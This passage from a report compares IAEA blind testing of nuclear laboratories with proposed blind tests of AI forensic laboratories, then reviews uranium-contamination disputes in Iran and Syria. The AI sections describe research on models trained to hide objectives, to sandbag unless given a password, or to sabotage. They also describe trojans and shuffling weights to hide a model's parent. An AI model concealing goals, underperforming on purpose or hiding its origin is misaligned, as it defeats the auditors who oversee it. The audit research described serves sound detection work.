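Few laboratories can do this work, so they have few outsiders to check them. SRNL counts seven American members in the network, about a quarter of the total. All five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows to keep nuclear weapons have laboratories in it. No country in Africa or the Middle East does, so a state there that disputes a result has no member laboratory of its own to consult. The network does include rivals such as the United States, Russia and China, which gives some protection against a joint attempt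 to frame a country, especially when the IAEA sends parts of one sample to more than one laboratory.

Outsiders also have little chance to judge individual laboratories. The Joint Research Centre's *NUSIMEP-9* (2018) promised participants full confidentiality about who had reported which result. A reader of the 2011 report can learn that eight of 17 answers for uranium-235 on the first disc were satisfactory, but not whether the laboratory that analysed a particular inspector's cloth gave one of those answers.

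After baseline sampling at a facility, the IAEA prepares a report to discuss with the inspected state. The report contains the measurements and any inconsistencies with the declared work. The IAEA may revise it if the state supplies relevant new information.

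## How could AI forensic laboratories be tested in the same way?

The IAEA can test a laboratory by including a cloth of known content among the real samples and checking what the laboratory reports. To test an AI forensic laboratory in the same way, the organisers would give it a model whose full training history they know and the laboratory does not. So far, the people who invent a forensic test have mostly also chosen the models they try it on, which is like a laboratory preparing its own control samples.

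### Models with known histories

The organisers would train a set of models and write a declaration for each, as a state might. Many declarations would be true. The others would be false in one of three ways:

- The declaration says that training began from random weights, but the organisers started from a published model.
- The declaration leaves out a collection of texts, such as a set of pirated books. A twin model, trained in the same way but without the books, carries the same declaration and is innocent.
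- The declaration understates the compute. One model with 8 billion weights trains on 15 trillion tokens and its twin on 1 trillion, and both declare 1 trillion.

Examiners have no reliable way to determine a model's training compute from its weights, so a careful laboratory should answer "cannot tell" for the last pair. The pair is still worth including because it would expose a laboratory that makes accusations anyway.

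The set should also contain difficult cases, such as a distilled model, a model whose parent is in nobody's reference collection, and a descendant whose hidden units the organisers have shuffled. Shuffling makes a test that compares rows of weights by position miss the relationship, and an owner could use it to hide a model's origin.

Before sending anything out, the organisers would strip names and dates from the files, replace them with codes, and deposit the answers with a third party. They would not tell the laboratories how many declarations were false. Every laboratory could receive exact copies of the same models.

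Control models would be harder to disguise than control cloths, which all look alike. A forensic laboratory would keep published models in its reference collection and recognise one immediately, so the organisers would have to train new ones. They could not reuse these in another blind test after releasing the answers. A laboratory that expects to examine some state's largest model will also guess from its size that a model with 8 billion weights is a test.

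### What the organisers could build on

The research models Pythia and OLMo come with public training data, and their training recipes are more useful for these tests than the models themselves. Organisers could repeat part of a recipe with one secret change, much as Banaei and colleagues inserted chosen documents into a stage of OLMo 2's training.

Nikolić and colleagues collected 100 models derived from ten popular parents, and a second set of 383 parent-and-child pairs from 57 parents, all from Hugging Face. Nobody had independently recorded which models descended from which, so the group relied mainly on what uploaders had written and, where necessary, on similarity between weights. These labels are fine for checking a test that uses only a model's answers, but a laboratory could not check a weight-comparison test against labels that came from comparing weights.

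Deliberately altered models exist in much larger numbers. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence community. Its contractors tried to detect trojans, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. The testing team, led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), built 19,264 models and tampered with roughly half of them.

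The contractors received some of the models for practice but never saw the rest. They sent their detection programs to NIST, which ran them on its own machines without internet access. The test was blind, but it covered only software and deliberately ruled out inspecting the models by hand.

False alarms were a major problem throughout. A badly trained network makes consistent mistakes that can look like a trojan's effects, so the testers had to make both their clean and altered models as accurate as possible. They set aside another 28,235 models that were surplus or not accurate enough. Organisers of a forensic test would need to take similar care, or laboratories might learn to spot hastily trained models instead of what the test is meant to detect.

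TrojAI is less helpful for large language models. Its two detection rounds on them included only 24 and 147 models, the largest with 9 billion weights. There is almost no basis for similar tests on the strongest models, because their developers keep the training data and compute secret.

### The 2025 experiment with a hidden objective

The closest thing to a blind test of examiners is a 2025 study, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, in which the researchers knew the model's objective and the examiners did not. The study did not concern the model's parent or its training compute.

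Developers often use a second program, called a reward model, to score a language model's answers during training. In one experiment, researchers trained a language model to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, such as that they score recipes higher for including chocolate, even where it makes no sense. The model learned to exploit these supposed preferences, and further training taught it to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what the researchers had planted, and three found the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

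Later researchers have used the same model to test new tools. *Diff Mining* (2026) looks for words that a model has become more likely to use since fine-tuning. Its list for this model included "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language that featured in another of the false beliefs. Given Spanish text, the method found colour words, which matched a belief that reward models favour them in Spanish answers. The method needs a copy of the model from before fine-tuning, so an examiner would first have to identify the parent model.

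Three of the four teams succeeded, which is a good result, but the test did not measure false alarms. The teams had no clean model to examine, so a team that flagged every model would have done well.

### Adding innocent models

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether examiners could detect sandbagging, in which a model conceals what it can do. One team at the UK AI Security Institute and two other organisations altered five copies of a Llama model with 70 billion weights. It trained two to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were not trained to sandbag, but the team gave some of the models harmless oddities, such as frequent double negatives, to mislead the examiners.

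A second team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three innocent models. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models further, it got two of the five right, which was still worse than guessing. The most useful technique was training a model on a single correct answer. This restored the full ability of every sandbagger, but it sometimes raised the scores of innocent models too.

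Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, report a much better result on an easier problem. At Anthropic, they trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage the company's work and kept two harmless versions for comparison. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher who does the same job in the company's real audits had two hours to review them. He identified all five models correctly. The agent's summary exposed only one of the three saboteurs, because averaging over thousands of conversations hid the evidence against the others.

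These saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did, but Taylor and colleagues' models came from a team that was trying to defeat the examiners. A state that had lied about a model would probably behave more like that team.

Examiners who expect to find something may also report it when it isn't there. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), a blind auditor read a model's answers and either described its hidden quirk or concluded that it had none. The auditor cleared an unaltered 70-billion-weight Llama model in only 49% of attempts under one prompt and 53% under another. When the prompt forbade the model to deny having a goal, the auditor rarely cleared a model that had no quirk. It mostly erred by naming a vague, harmless goal that would fit almost any model.

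### How the making of a control affects the result

Sheshadri and colleagues released 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests. They planted each behaviour by training some models on documents that described it and others on conversations that demonstrated it. They then trained the models not to confess, using a milder method for some and a harsher one for others.

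An automated investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools, making up to ten guesses each time. It succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary chat alone and 58% with the best tool. Averaged over the tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession. It succeeded in 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and had the harsher training.

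Access to the weights gave a modest benefit on the easiest group of models, where five tools that read or change a model's internal activations raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the harsher training, the tools did slightly worse than chat alone. All 56 models had the problem being tested for, so this experiment also did not measure false alarms.

A laboratory's score could therefore more than double just because the organisers chose an easier way of making the controls. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds that nobody knows whether a tool that finds planted behaviours will also find those that arise naturally in training. This may be less of a problem for forensic traces, since a developer who uses a hidden parent model does the same thing as an organiser who plants one.

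Organisers would also have to certify their controls. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 *AuditBench* models before using them. A model passed if it showed its documented behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and did so far more often than the unaltered original. Only seven passed, so an examiner who reported nothing unusual about one of the other six might have been right.

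A successful detection can also depend on a hint. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) compared a model's activations with those of a reference panel and ranked what the panel could not explain. The planted objective, in one case promoting an invented brand of mousse, ranked first in all six runs. But the paper produced the ranking by contrasting text related to the objective with ordinary text, and a blind laboratory would not know which text to choose.

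### How many innocent models a test needs

If a laboratory wrongly flags a share p of innocent models, the chance that it clears all n innocent models in a test is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 300 models and a p of 1%, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. If a laboratory clears all 300, the organisers can therefore be 95% confident that its false-alarm rate is below about 1%. This upper limit is approximately 3 ÷ n.

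A single mistake raises the limit to about 1.6%, and the organisers would need around 470 models to bring it back to 1%. The same reasoning shows that a handful of models can be enough to discredit a method but not to vindicate one. Treutlein and colleagues' auditor cleared both of the innocent models it examined, which is compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 78%. Taylor and colleagues' examiners accused all three of their innocent models, so their false-alarm rate on such misleading models was probably above 37%.

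A 1% limit on the false-match rate would be good enough for checking one declared model against one suspected parent, but far too weak for searching a million published models. To show that the rate is below one in 100,000, the organisers would need some 300,000 innocent models. Nobody will train that many, so laboratories would have to calculate such low rates from a statistical argument, as Zhu and colleagues do by shuffling hidden units. The organisers could then use the controls to check whether the argument's assumptions fail badly.

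The 300 models also have to be independent. If they all descend from ten parents, a test that works on one descendant will probably work on its siblings, so the evidence may be worth little more than results from ten models, for which the limit is 26%.

The organisers also need models with known violations. If a laboratory detects a hidden parent model in all 59 of 59 test cases, its detection rate is above 95% with 95% confidence. Testing for hidden training data would require another 59 models, and testing for understated compute would require 59 more.

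### What the models would cost

Training 300 independent models from scratch is affordable only if they are small. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent:

| Operations per model | Cost of one model | Cost of 300 models |
|---|---|---|
| 4.8 × 10²² (8 billion weights, 1 trillion tokens) | $67,000 | $20 million |
| 10²⁵ (the EU's threshold) | $14 million | $4.2 billion |
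| 10²⁶ | $139 million | $42 billion |

Salaries, failed runs and the guilty models would add to these costs. A government could afford the first row, but hardly the other two.

One way to save money is to use published models as innocent controls for tests that run as fixed programs, since a program with no list of known models can't identify a famous one and adjust the result in its favour. The supply is limited, though. A program that made no mistakes on the 57 independent parents that Nikolić and colleagues collected could still have a false-alarm rate of 5%. Examiners who use their own judgement would need new models in any case.

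The second is to ask developers for retired models with their training records. Ten donated models would support only the weak limit of 26%, but they would show whether a method that works on small models fails completely on large ones. The organisers would have to check the records, for example by repeating segments of the training as Choi and colleagues propose, because a developer could donate a model with false records.

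Tests on small models may overstate or understate how well a method works on large ones. In TrojAI, statistical analysis of weights worked best on small models, and in large ones the traces of a trojan became too faint to stand out. Membership inference also weakened with size in Hayes and colleagues' experiments. But the training-order test of Kuditipudi and colleagues gave its weakest results mostly on the smallest models. Frontier models also go through long reinforcement learning, which a cheap control model would probably lack. The organisers should therefore report a false-alarm rate measured on models with 8 billion weights as evidence about models of that size.

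### Where the laboratories could be

National institutes are the obvious hosts for these tests. NIST has already run other people's detection programs on secret models, and the UK AI Security Institute has organised a blind test of examiners. But a state accused by an American or British laboratory would want other countries' laboratories to repeat the work, as they can in the IAEA's network. Developers have the largest models and the best records, and Treutlein and colleagues' audit shows that they can run a fair test internally, but they would still be assessing their own work.

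Independent nonprofit organisations are a third possibility. The best known, METR, tests advanced AI models and raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. This year, attackers stole one of its keys for using public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but it would be a far more valuable target if it held the weights of a frontier model.

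It may be safest to keep the weights where they are. The laboratory could send its program to the model, as in TrojAI, but that leaves out the human judgement that Treutlein and colleagues found essential. Examiners could instead travel to the model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes small computing clusters that rival states would secure together, so that neither could steal what the other had loaded. Nobody has built one for this purpose, and the paper lists doing so as an unsolved engineering task.

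Some tests also need confidential information besides model weights. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer disclose the training order of only one part of the text, such as the Wikipedia articles, so a third party could check the result of their training-order test. Using fewer passages would make the test less powerful.

### What outside evaluators can see in late 2026

Outside evaluators have gained much more access this year. Until recently, they often tested only the final version of a model shortly before its release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo argues that such testing comes too late to find problems that arise while a company is using a model internally. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including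 the models' unedited reasoning, but decided which non-public information METR could disclose.

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the six researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can demand redactions in a few categories agreed beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic also requires its evaluators to hold no shares in the company.

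OpenAI followed on 16 November, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. The terms differ. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, who will examine whether training encourages models to undermine their own safeguards and whether anyone would notice.

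Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out stricter conditions for a six-week visit:

- OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on each request for further access.
- Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace.
- OpenAI may ask for redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
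- A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full report.

Transluce itself says that this is not comparable to employee-level access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access in September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz's commentary *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the company has not kept the promise.

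The assessors study how models behave and whether a company's tests and monitors would catch dangerous behaviour, which is not forensic work. The company invites them in, and they can ask its staff how a model was made. A forensic laboratory would start with a model file and a declaration it had reason to doubt, and would try to establish the model's parent, training data or compute.

Embedded evaluators could still help create the missing frontier-scale controls. Anthropic considers its compute and training information too sensitive to publish, and gives this as a reason for giving evaluators inside access instead. A team with such access could check the history of a retired model and seal the answers before a forensic laboratory examined the weights. Publishing the result might be harder, because Anthropic can redact information about model architecture. For a mixture-of-experts model,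 nobody can check a compute estimate without knowing how many weights are active for each token.

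## When were claims of innocent uranium contamination right?

When unexplained uranium particles turn up in a country, its government usually says they came from somewhere else. Inspectors can't dismiss this, because particles do travel. They have to work out what else would be true if the government were right, then look for it.

The IAEA has assessed claims of innocent contamination in Iran and Syria several times since 2003. Iran's claim was right for most of the highly enriched uranium particles that inspectors first found there. Iran later blamed saboteurs for particles at two other places, but the IAEA did not find that credible. Syria blamed Israeli missiles for the particles found there, and the uranium that its new government disclosed in 2026 makes that explanation very hard to believe.

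### Second-hand centrifuges

A centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas so fast that the heavier uranium-238 drifts towards the wall. From 2003, inspectors wiped surfaces where Iran said it had made, used or stored centrifuge parts. Laboratories found particles of low-enriched and highly enriched uranium that matched nothing in Iran's declared stocks. Iran said it had never enriched uranium beyond 1.2% uranium-235 in centrifuges, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2005). So either someone else had made the highly enriched particles or Iran was hiding a much more advanced programme.

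Iran said the particles had arrived on imported centrifuge parts. This contradicted its earlier claim to inspectors that it had developed its centrifuges without foreign help. But the inspectors could check the new explanation, because Iran had bought the parts from a black-market network built around the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, and similar parts still existed outside Iran.

In January 2005 inspectors returned to places in another country where Iran said the dealers had stored the parts before shipping them. They took more samples at one of these places in March. On 21 May a different country sent the IAEA some centrifuge parts. The IAEA did not name the country, but most accounts identify it as Pakistan. The agency's own laboratory finished analysing swipes from these parts in early August.

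Parts that had never been in Iran could not have picked up Iranian uranium. If they carried the same kinds of highly enriched particles as the Iranian sites, Iran's account would be much more likely. If they carried quite different particles, or none, Iran would need another explanation. The IAEA concluded that, for most of the highly enriched particles, the results "tend, on balance, to support" Iran's account.

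The conclusion covered only most of the highly enriched particles, so some still had no confirmed source, and it did not cover the low-enriched ones. Those were harder to explain because Iran had enriched some uranium itself. In 1999 and 2002 it had tested centrifuges with uranium gas at a workshop of the Kalaye Electric Company, and it had also used lasers to enrich uranium. It declared none of this work at the time. A low-enriched particle could therefore have come from Pakistan or from Iran's own experiments.

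Iran had also made the inspectors' work harder. It refused their first request to take samples at the Kalaye workshop in 2003, and by the time it allowed sampling that August, it had substantially altered the building. The swipes still picked up enriched uranium particles.

Iran was therefore right about the source of most of the highly enriched particles, but it was also breaking its safeguards agreement. The agency's list of Iran's failures included unreported uranium imports, the enrichment tests, the separation of a little plutonium and "extensive concealment activities". An innocent explanation for a particle clears a state only of the suspicions that inspectors based on that particle.

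### Checking the rest of Iran's story

The inspectors also compared Iran's account of the purchases with documents and witnesses. Iran produced shipping papers for four deliveries in 1994 and 1995. According to these papers, the first parts arrived in January 1994, but Iran had said its officials first met the dealers in October of that year. Iran then said that one of the officials had made two earlier trips, in August and December 1993, and stamps in his passport appeared to confirm them. The shipping papers did not describe the contents of the deliveries, which the inspectors most wanted to know.

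By November 2007, the IAEA had interviewed Libyan officials and members of the network and concluded that Libya had originally ordered most of the equipment Iran received between 1994 and 1996 (*Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, 2007). The agency found Iran's account of its 1987 purchases consistent with other information. It could not confirm that the dealers, rather than Iran, had proposed the 1993 deal.

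One question about contamination was still open. Inspectors had found uranium particles on equipment at a technical university, and in September 2007 the agency asked Iran what the equipment was for and who had used it. It asked in particular about the Physics Research Centre, a body with military links that had worked at a site called Lavisan-Shian. In February 2008, nearly five years after the first enriched particles were found, the agency judged Iran's explanation "not inconsistent" with its data and no longer treated the question as outstanding.

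During the same investigation, Iran also had to explain some plutonium, whose age inspectors could estimate. Iran said it had separated small amounts between 1988 and 1993, so the solutions that inspectors sampled in September 2004 should have been roughly 12 to 16 years old. They appeared to be younger. In April 2005, Iran told the IAEA that its staff had repurified the contents of two bottles, one in 1995 and the other in 1998, and had made a small plutonium disc each time.

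Purification resets the age that dating measures, so this could explain the result. It also implied that the two discs would be about ten and seven years old. The inspectors asked for the discs, and Iran shipped them to the agency's laboratory. In August 2007 the IAEA announced that the plutonium question was resolved.

### Particles at 83.7% in Fordow

In January 2023 inspectors took samples at Fordow, a declared enrichment plant where Iran was enriching uranium to 60%. Some particles contained up to 83.7% uranium-235, close to the 90% typical of weapons. Iran said the enrichment level had fluctuated unintentionally, perhaps when it started making 60% uranium or replaced a cylinder of feed gas.

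An accidental overshoot is physically plausible. Operators link centrifuges into cascades, in which each stage passes slightly richer gas to the next. If they draw off the product more slowly than usual, it comes out richer. The flows also take time to settle when a cascade starts up. A brief overshoot would leave a few particles at 83.7%, but so would a short, deliberate trial of higher enrichment.

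An analyst could not distinguish the two from the particles, but inspectors could find out whether Iran had made a large amount of 83.7% uranium. A bomb's worth, about 30 kilograms, would have required at least 42 kilograms of Iran's 60% uranium. Fordow was a declared plant, so the inspectors could check its stocks and operating records for a loss of that size. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said that Iran had not accumulated uranium at the higher level.

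In May 2023 the agency reported that the information Iran provided was not inconsistent with Iran's explanation, and that it had no further questions for the time being. It did not say that the overshoot was an accident.

### Four undeclared places

The disputes that began in 2019 concerned four places Iran had never declared: Lavisan-Shian, Varamin, Marivan and Turquzabad. Much of the information about them came from Israel. Inspectors then took their own samples at Turquzabad in 2019 and at Varamin and Marivan in 2020, and the IAEA (2025) reports that samples from all three contained anthropogenic uranium.

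IAEA inspectors did not sample Lavisan-Shian again. Iran had razed the site years earlier, and samples taken there in 2004 had shown no nuclear material. The IAEA warned at the time that the razing would have made any uranium in the soil very difficult to detect.

The dispute came to a head on 31 May 2025, when the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) told member states that Iran had not given technically credible explanations for undeclared material and activities at Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad. Iran answered within days. The table sets the agency's allegations about each place beside the reply, as Iran's Permanent Mission in Vienna (2025) gave it in its *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran*:

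| Place | What the IAEA alleges | Iran's account of the place | Iran's account of changes to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lavisan-Shian | Work on a neutron source driven by explosives | An issue that the IAEA closed in 2004 | The city took the land for an expressway |
| Varamin | A pilot-scale plant, 1999 to 2003 | A plant extracting sodium sulphate, closed in 2004 | Work on one building, for a new use |
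| Marivan | Explosive tests involving neutron detectors | Mine buildings, and a bunker for defusing old munitions | Scrap collectors demolished an abandoned building |
| Turquzabad | A store for nuclear material or contaminated equipment | Ordinary warehouses and a scrap yard | The tenant made minor alterations for the landlord |

Iran said that the depleted uranium particles at Marivan could have come from instruments and equipment at the old mine. In May 2023 the IAEA accepted this as a possible explanation and had no more questions about the particles.

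But the agency returned to Marivan in its May 2025 report, because its suspicions about explosive tests did not depend on uranium. It had photographs that seemed to show neutron detectors, which would be useful for checking whether a test device worked. Iran says the photographs came from Israel and that their authenticity is highly questionable. Whoever is right, the mine could explain the depleted uranium and the tests could still have happened.

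Iran's account of Varamin implied that inspectors might find traces of sodium sulphate there, but they found none. Iran's Permanent Mission in Vienna objects that the absence of traces does not rule out extraction at the site. The objection is reasonable, because sodium sulphate dissolves easily in water and the plant had supposedly been closed for 16 years when the inspectors came. However, an industrial plant should also have left contracts, customers and former workers. Even if Iran had proved that the plant existed, it would still have needed to explain the uranium, since extracting sodium sulphate does not require processed uranium.

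### The sabotage claim

Iran says that someone planted the uranium at Varamin and Turquzabad. It says that its security authorities found signs of sabotage, that it presented some of them to a senior IAEA official on 28 May 2025, and that more documents might follow. Inspectors had taken the samples at Turquzabad about six years earlier.

Sabotage is possible. Iran points out that Israel, the source of much of the information against it, has also attacked its facilities and killed its scientists. But inspectors can hardly test a claim of sabotage without details of who planted the material, when and how. A competent saboteur would plant whatever looked most incriminating, so almost any set of particles would fit such a claim.

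The containers at Turquzabad also make the claim less likely, because the IAEA believes somebody removed them intact. The Jakarta Post's *IAEA report spells out past secret nuclear activities in Iran* (2025) quotes the agency's conclusion that material or heavily contaminated equipment from the old programme was at the site between 2009 and 2018. Iran says that workers cut the containers up on the spot, and it showed inspectors a film to prove that this can be done quickly. Iran has no recording of what happened, because it installed cameras only after the site appeared in the news.

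The agency also argues that particles at Turquzabad have the same signature as particles from the Jabr Ibn Hayan laboratory in Tehran, where Iran kept uranium under IAEA seal. If so, a saboteur would have needed uranium that matched Iran's own. Iran calls this argument unprecedented and says nobody gave it the supporting information. If that is true, the complaint is serious, because Iran can't answer a comparison it hasn't seen.

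The IAEA's account also has gaps. According to Iran, the agency has no explanation for some uranium at Turquzabad enriched up to 18%. Contaminated centrifuge parts like those Iran had imported earlier might be the source, but confirming that would require a comparison like the one in 2005.

Iran's objections about procedure vary in strength. Iran notes that the IAEA's Board of Governors, the 35 member states that oversee the agency's work, closed its consideration of Iran's past activities in 2015. Inspectors had not yet collected the particles, so that decision could not have settled how to interpret them. Iran has a better case on Lavisan-Shian, where the agency's claims about a neutron source are new and not based on samples. Iran says the agency published these claims without discussing them with it first.

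The IAEA nevertheless concluded that Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Marivan had belonged to an "undeclared structured nuclear program" that lasted until the early 2000s. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report* notes that the agency had not previously disclosed its view that all four places were directly connected with each other and with uranium missing from Iran's accounts. Iran denies that any uranium was missing.

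### After the bombing of Iran

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement for failing to cooperate over undeclared material and activities. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. The agency withdrew its inspectors. A deal to let them return collapsed that November, and the United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026. The IAEA's June report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), states that Iran had not engaged with the agency on the unresolved questions during the previous quarter.

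Little had changed by late November. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports that the only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power station. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". Iran says it can't discuss monitoring while it faces military threats, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

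The IAEA now has more urgent worries in Iran than the old particles. Before the first attacks, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60%, and the agency does not know where it is now. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), Iran has also not let inspectors see an enrichment plant at Isfahan that it declared last year.

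The bombing will make future sampling harder to interpret. It may have scattered enriched uranium from declared plants, and people who clear the rubble could carry it elsewhere. If inspectors return and find enriched particles in an unexpected building, Iran will have an innocent explanation that may well be true. The inspectors would then need good samples from the bombed plants for comparison.

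### Syria and the missiles

Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour, in eastern Syria, on 6 September 2007. Satellite images showed large-scale clearing and levelling at the site by 24 October. In April 2008, the IAEA received information that the building had been a nearly finished nuclear reactor with no fuel in it. Syria said that it had been a military building with no nuclear purpose.

Inspectors visited on 23 June 2008 and took samples. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2008) reports a "significant number" of natural uranium particles. They had the same isotopic composition as uranium in ordinary soil, but the laboratories could tell that the uranium had been chemically processed. Syria had declared no natural uranium, and the alleged reactor was of a type that runs on it.

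In a letter that November, Syria said it found the small number of particles strange. One sample contained three, while four others from within 30 metres contained none. Syria said the only possible explanation was that Israel had put uranium in its missiles to make them more destructive.

The uneven pattern gives the missile theory little support. If each of the three particles had been equally likely to land in any of the five samples, independently of the others, all three would have ended up in the same one only 4% of the time (1/5 × 1/5). They may have come from a single crumb that broke up, or from one contaminated object. An explosion would be more likely to spread uranium widely, although the bulldozers could have rearranged it afterwards.

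The missile claim could be tested more directly. Armies use uranium in some weapons because it is very dense, but they normally use depleted uranium. Particles from such a weapon should contain much less than 0.7% uranium-235 and have the chemical make-up of a metal part that has burned or shattered. Several laboratories in the agency's network analysed the samples again and found more particles. The IAEA's February 2009 report on Syria concluded that the particles' isotopes, chemical composition and shapes were all inconsistent with uranium munitions, and that there was a "low probability" that missiles were the source.

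The agency did not rule out the theory that the uranium came from Israeli missiles, because it had not seen the missiles or the wreckage. In November 2008 it had asked Syria for access to the debris and asked Israel for information about its munitions. Israel replied only that it rejected the claim and "could not have been the source". Syria said that it had disposed of the debris and that the agency had asked too late. The request came almost 15 months after the raid, partly because nobody had told the agency about the building for the first seven months.

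If Israel had used uranium weapons, their fragments in the rubble would have been Syria's best evidence. Syria had cleared the site before anyone accused it of having a reactor there, and it never produced a fragment. It also shared no study of the bombing, although the agency asked whether it had made one.

### Particles at the Damascus reactor

Routine samples taken in August 2008 at a small declared research reactor in Damascus also contained processed natural uranium, of a type that Syria had not declared there. The IAEA's June 2009 report on Syria raised the possibility of a connection with the particles found at Dair Alzour. Nobody had bombed the Damascus reactor, so missiles could not explain the particles at both sites if they had the same source.

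Syria first suggested that these particles had come from reference materials or a shielded transport container. Inspectors returned to take samples, and the results supported neither explanation. In November 2009 Syria instead pointed to uranium ore concentrate from a pilot plant at Homs and to undeclared uranyl nitrate, a uranium compound, some of which was imported.

The inspectors sampled these materials too. The IAEA's February 2010 report on Syria confirms that they matched Syria's description. This better explanation also revealed more nuclear material that Syria should have reported. When the agency wrote the report, it was still seeking a full account, including which experiments could have left the particles.

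Uranium was only part of the evidence about the bombed building. Satellite images from before and just after the raid showed a structure similar in size and layout to the shielding of a reactor. The site's pumps could supply enough cooling water for a reactor of the alleged size, 25 megawatts of heat. Syria had said that the area's electricity supply was too poor for a reactor, but inspectors saw enough capacity to run the pumps. Syria had also bought large quantities of graphite, which such reactors need, and the agency could not confirm the civilian reasons it gave for the purchases.

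In 2008 the agency said it could not rule out a non-nuclear purpose for the building. In 2011 it concluded that the building was "very likely" to have been a reactor, according to The Jerusalem Post. The Board then found Syria in breach of its obligations and reported the country to the UN Security Council.

### What Syria disclosed in 2026

The investigation made little progress until 2024, when the Assad government let inspectors sample three places that the agency thought had served the reactor. Samples from one contained many particles of processed natural uranium. Arms Control Today (2025) reports that some of these were consistent with turning ore concentrate into uranium oxide, a step in making fuel. After Assad fell in December 2024, the new government could not explain the particles but promised the inspectors unrestricted access.

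On 17 July 2026 Syria's new government wrote to the IAEA that it had found nuclear material at a site unknown to the agency. Grossi visited Damascus and the site a month later (Davenport, 2026, *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA*). At first it was unclear what the material was. An American official told Axios that it included yellowcake, which is uranium ore concentrate (*Scoop*, 2026).

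Inspectors found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, 55 of them in fuel rods and the rest scrap and waste, according to Murphy (2026), *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran*. The fuel had come from a plant in Syria that the former government had never declared. North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon, which has about the same power as the one alleged in Syria, takes roughly 50 tonnes of uranium fuel.

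Meanwhile, workers were excavating the bombed site. On 29 August inspectors saw the exposed cooling system and confirmed that it was consistent with a reactor, according to the Associated Press' *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026). On 9 September the Board decided that Syria was no longer in non-compliance.

These discoveries confirm the agency's 2011 conclusion. Syria was building a reactor and had made the fuel for it. The discoveries also remove one of the main difficulties with the 2008 particles, which was that no one could identify a stock of natural uranium in Syria that they might have come from.

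They don't prove that the particles came from that stock. The published accounts mention no comparison between the particles and the newly found metal. The rods were at another site, and the original allegation was that no fuel had reached the reactor. The rods' metal cladding would also have kept most of the uranium inside. Dust from the fuel plant is a more likely source, since workers or equipment could have carried it to the building, but this is still a guess.

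The IAEA may be able to check, because it can now compare archived samples with pieces of the fuel, the scrap and the waste. Uranium-234 and impurities might link the samples to this material, although each particle contains few of those atoms. A match across many particles would be good evidence that both came from the same programme. A mismatch would be harder to interpret, because Syria may have used several batches of uranium and kept only some.

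The missile explanation is much weaker than it was in 2009. It now requires that Israel used natural uranium where armies normally use depleted uranium, that the resulting particles did not look like munitions residue, and that the target happened to be a reactor designed to run on natural uranium. Britain's representative told the Board that her government was still waiting to learn the origin of the material (Farrey, 2026, *Syria*). Hürriyet Daily News' *UN report says Syria was building nuclear reactor* reports that the agency was also awaiting results from samples taken at two other places, where inspectors had seen no nuclear material or equipment.

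### What decided the disputes

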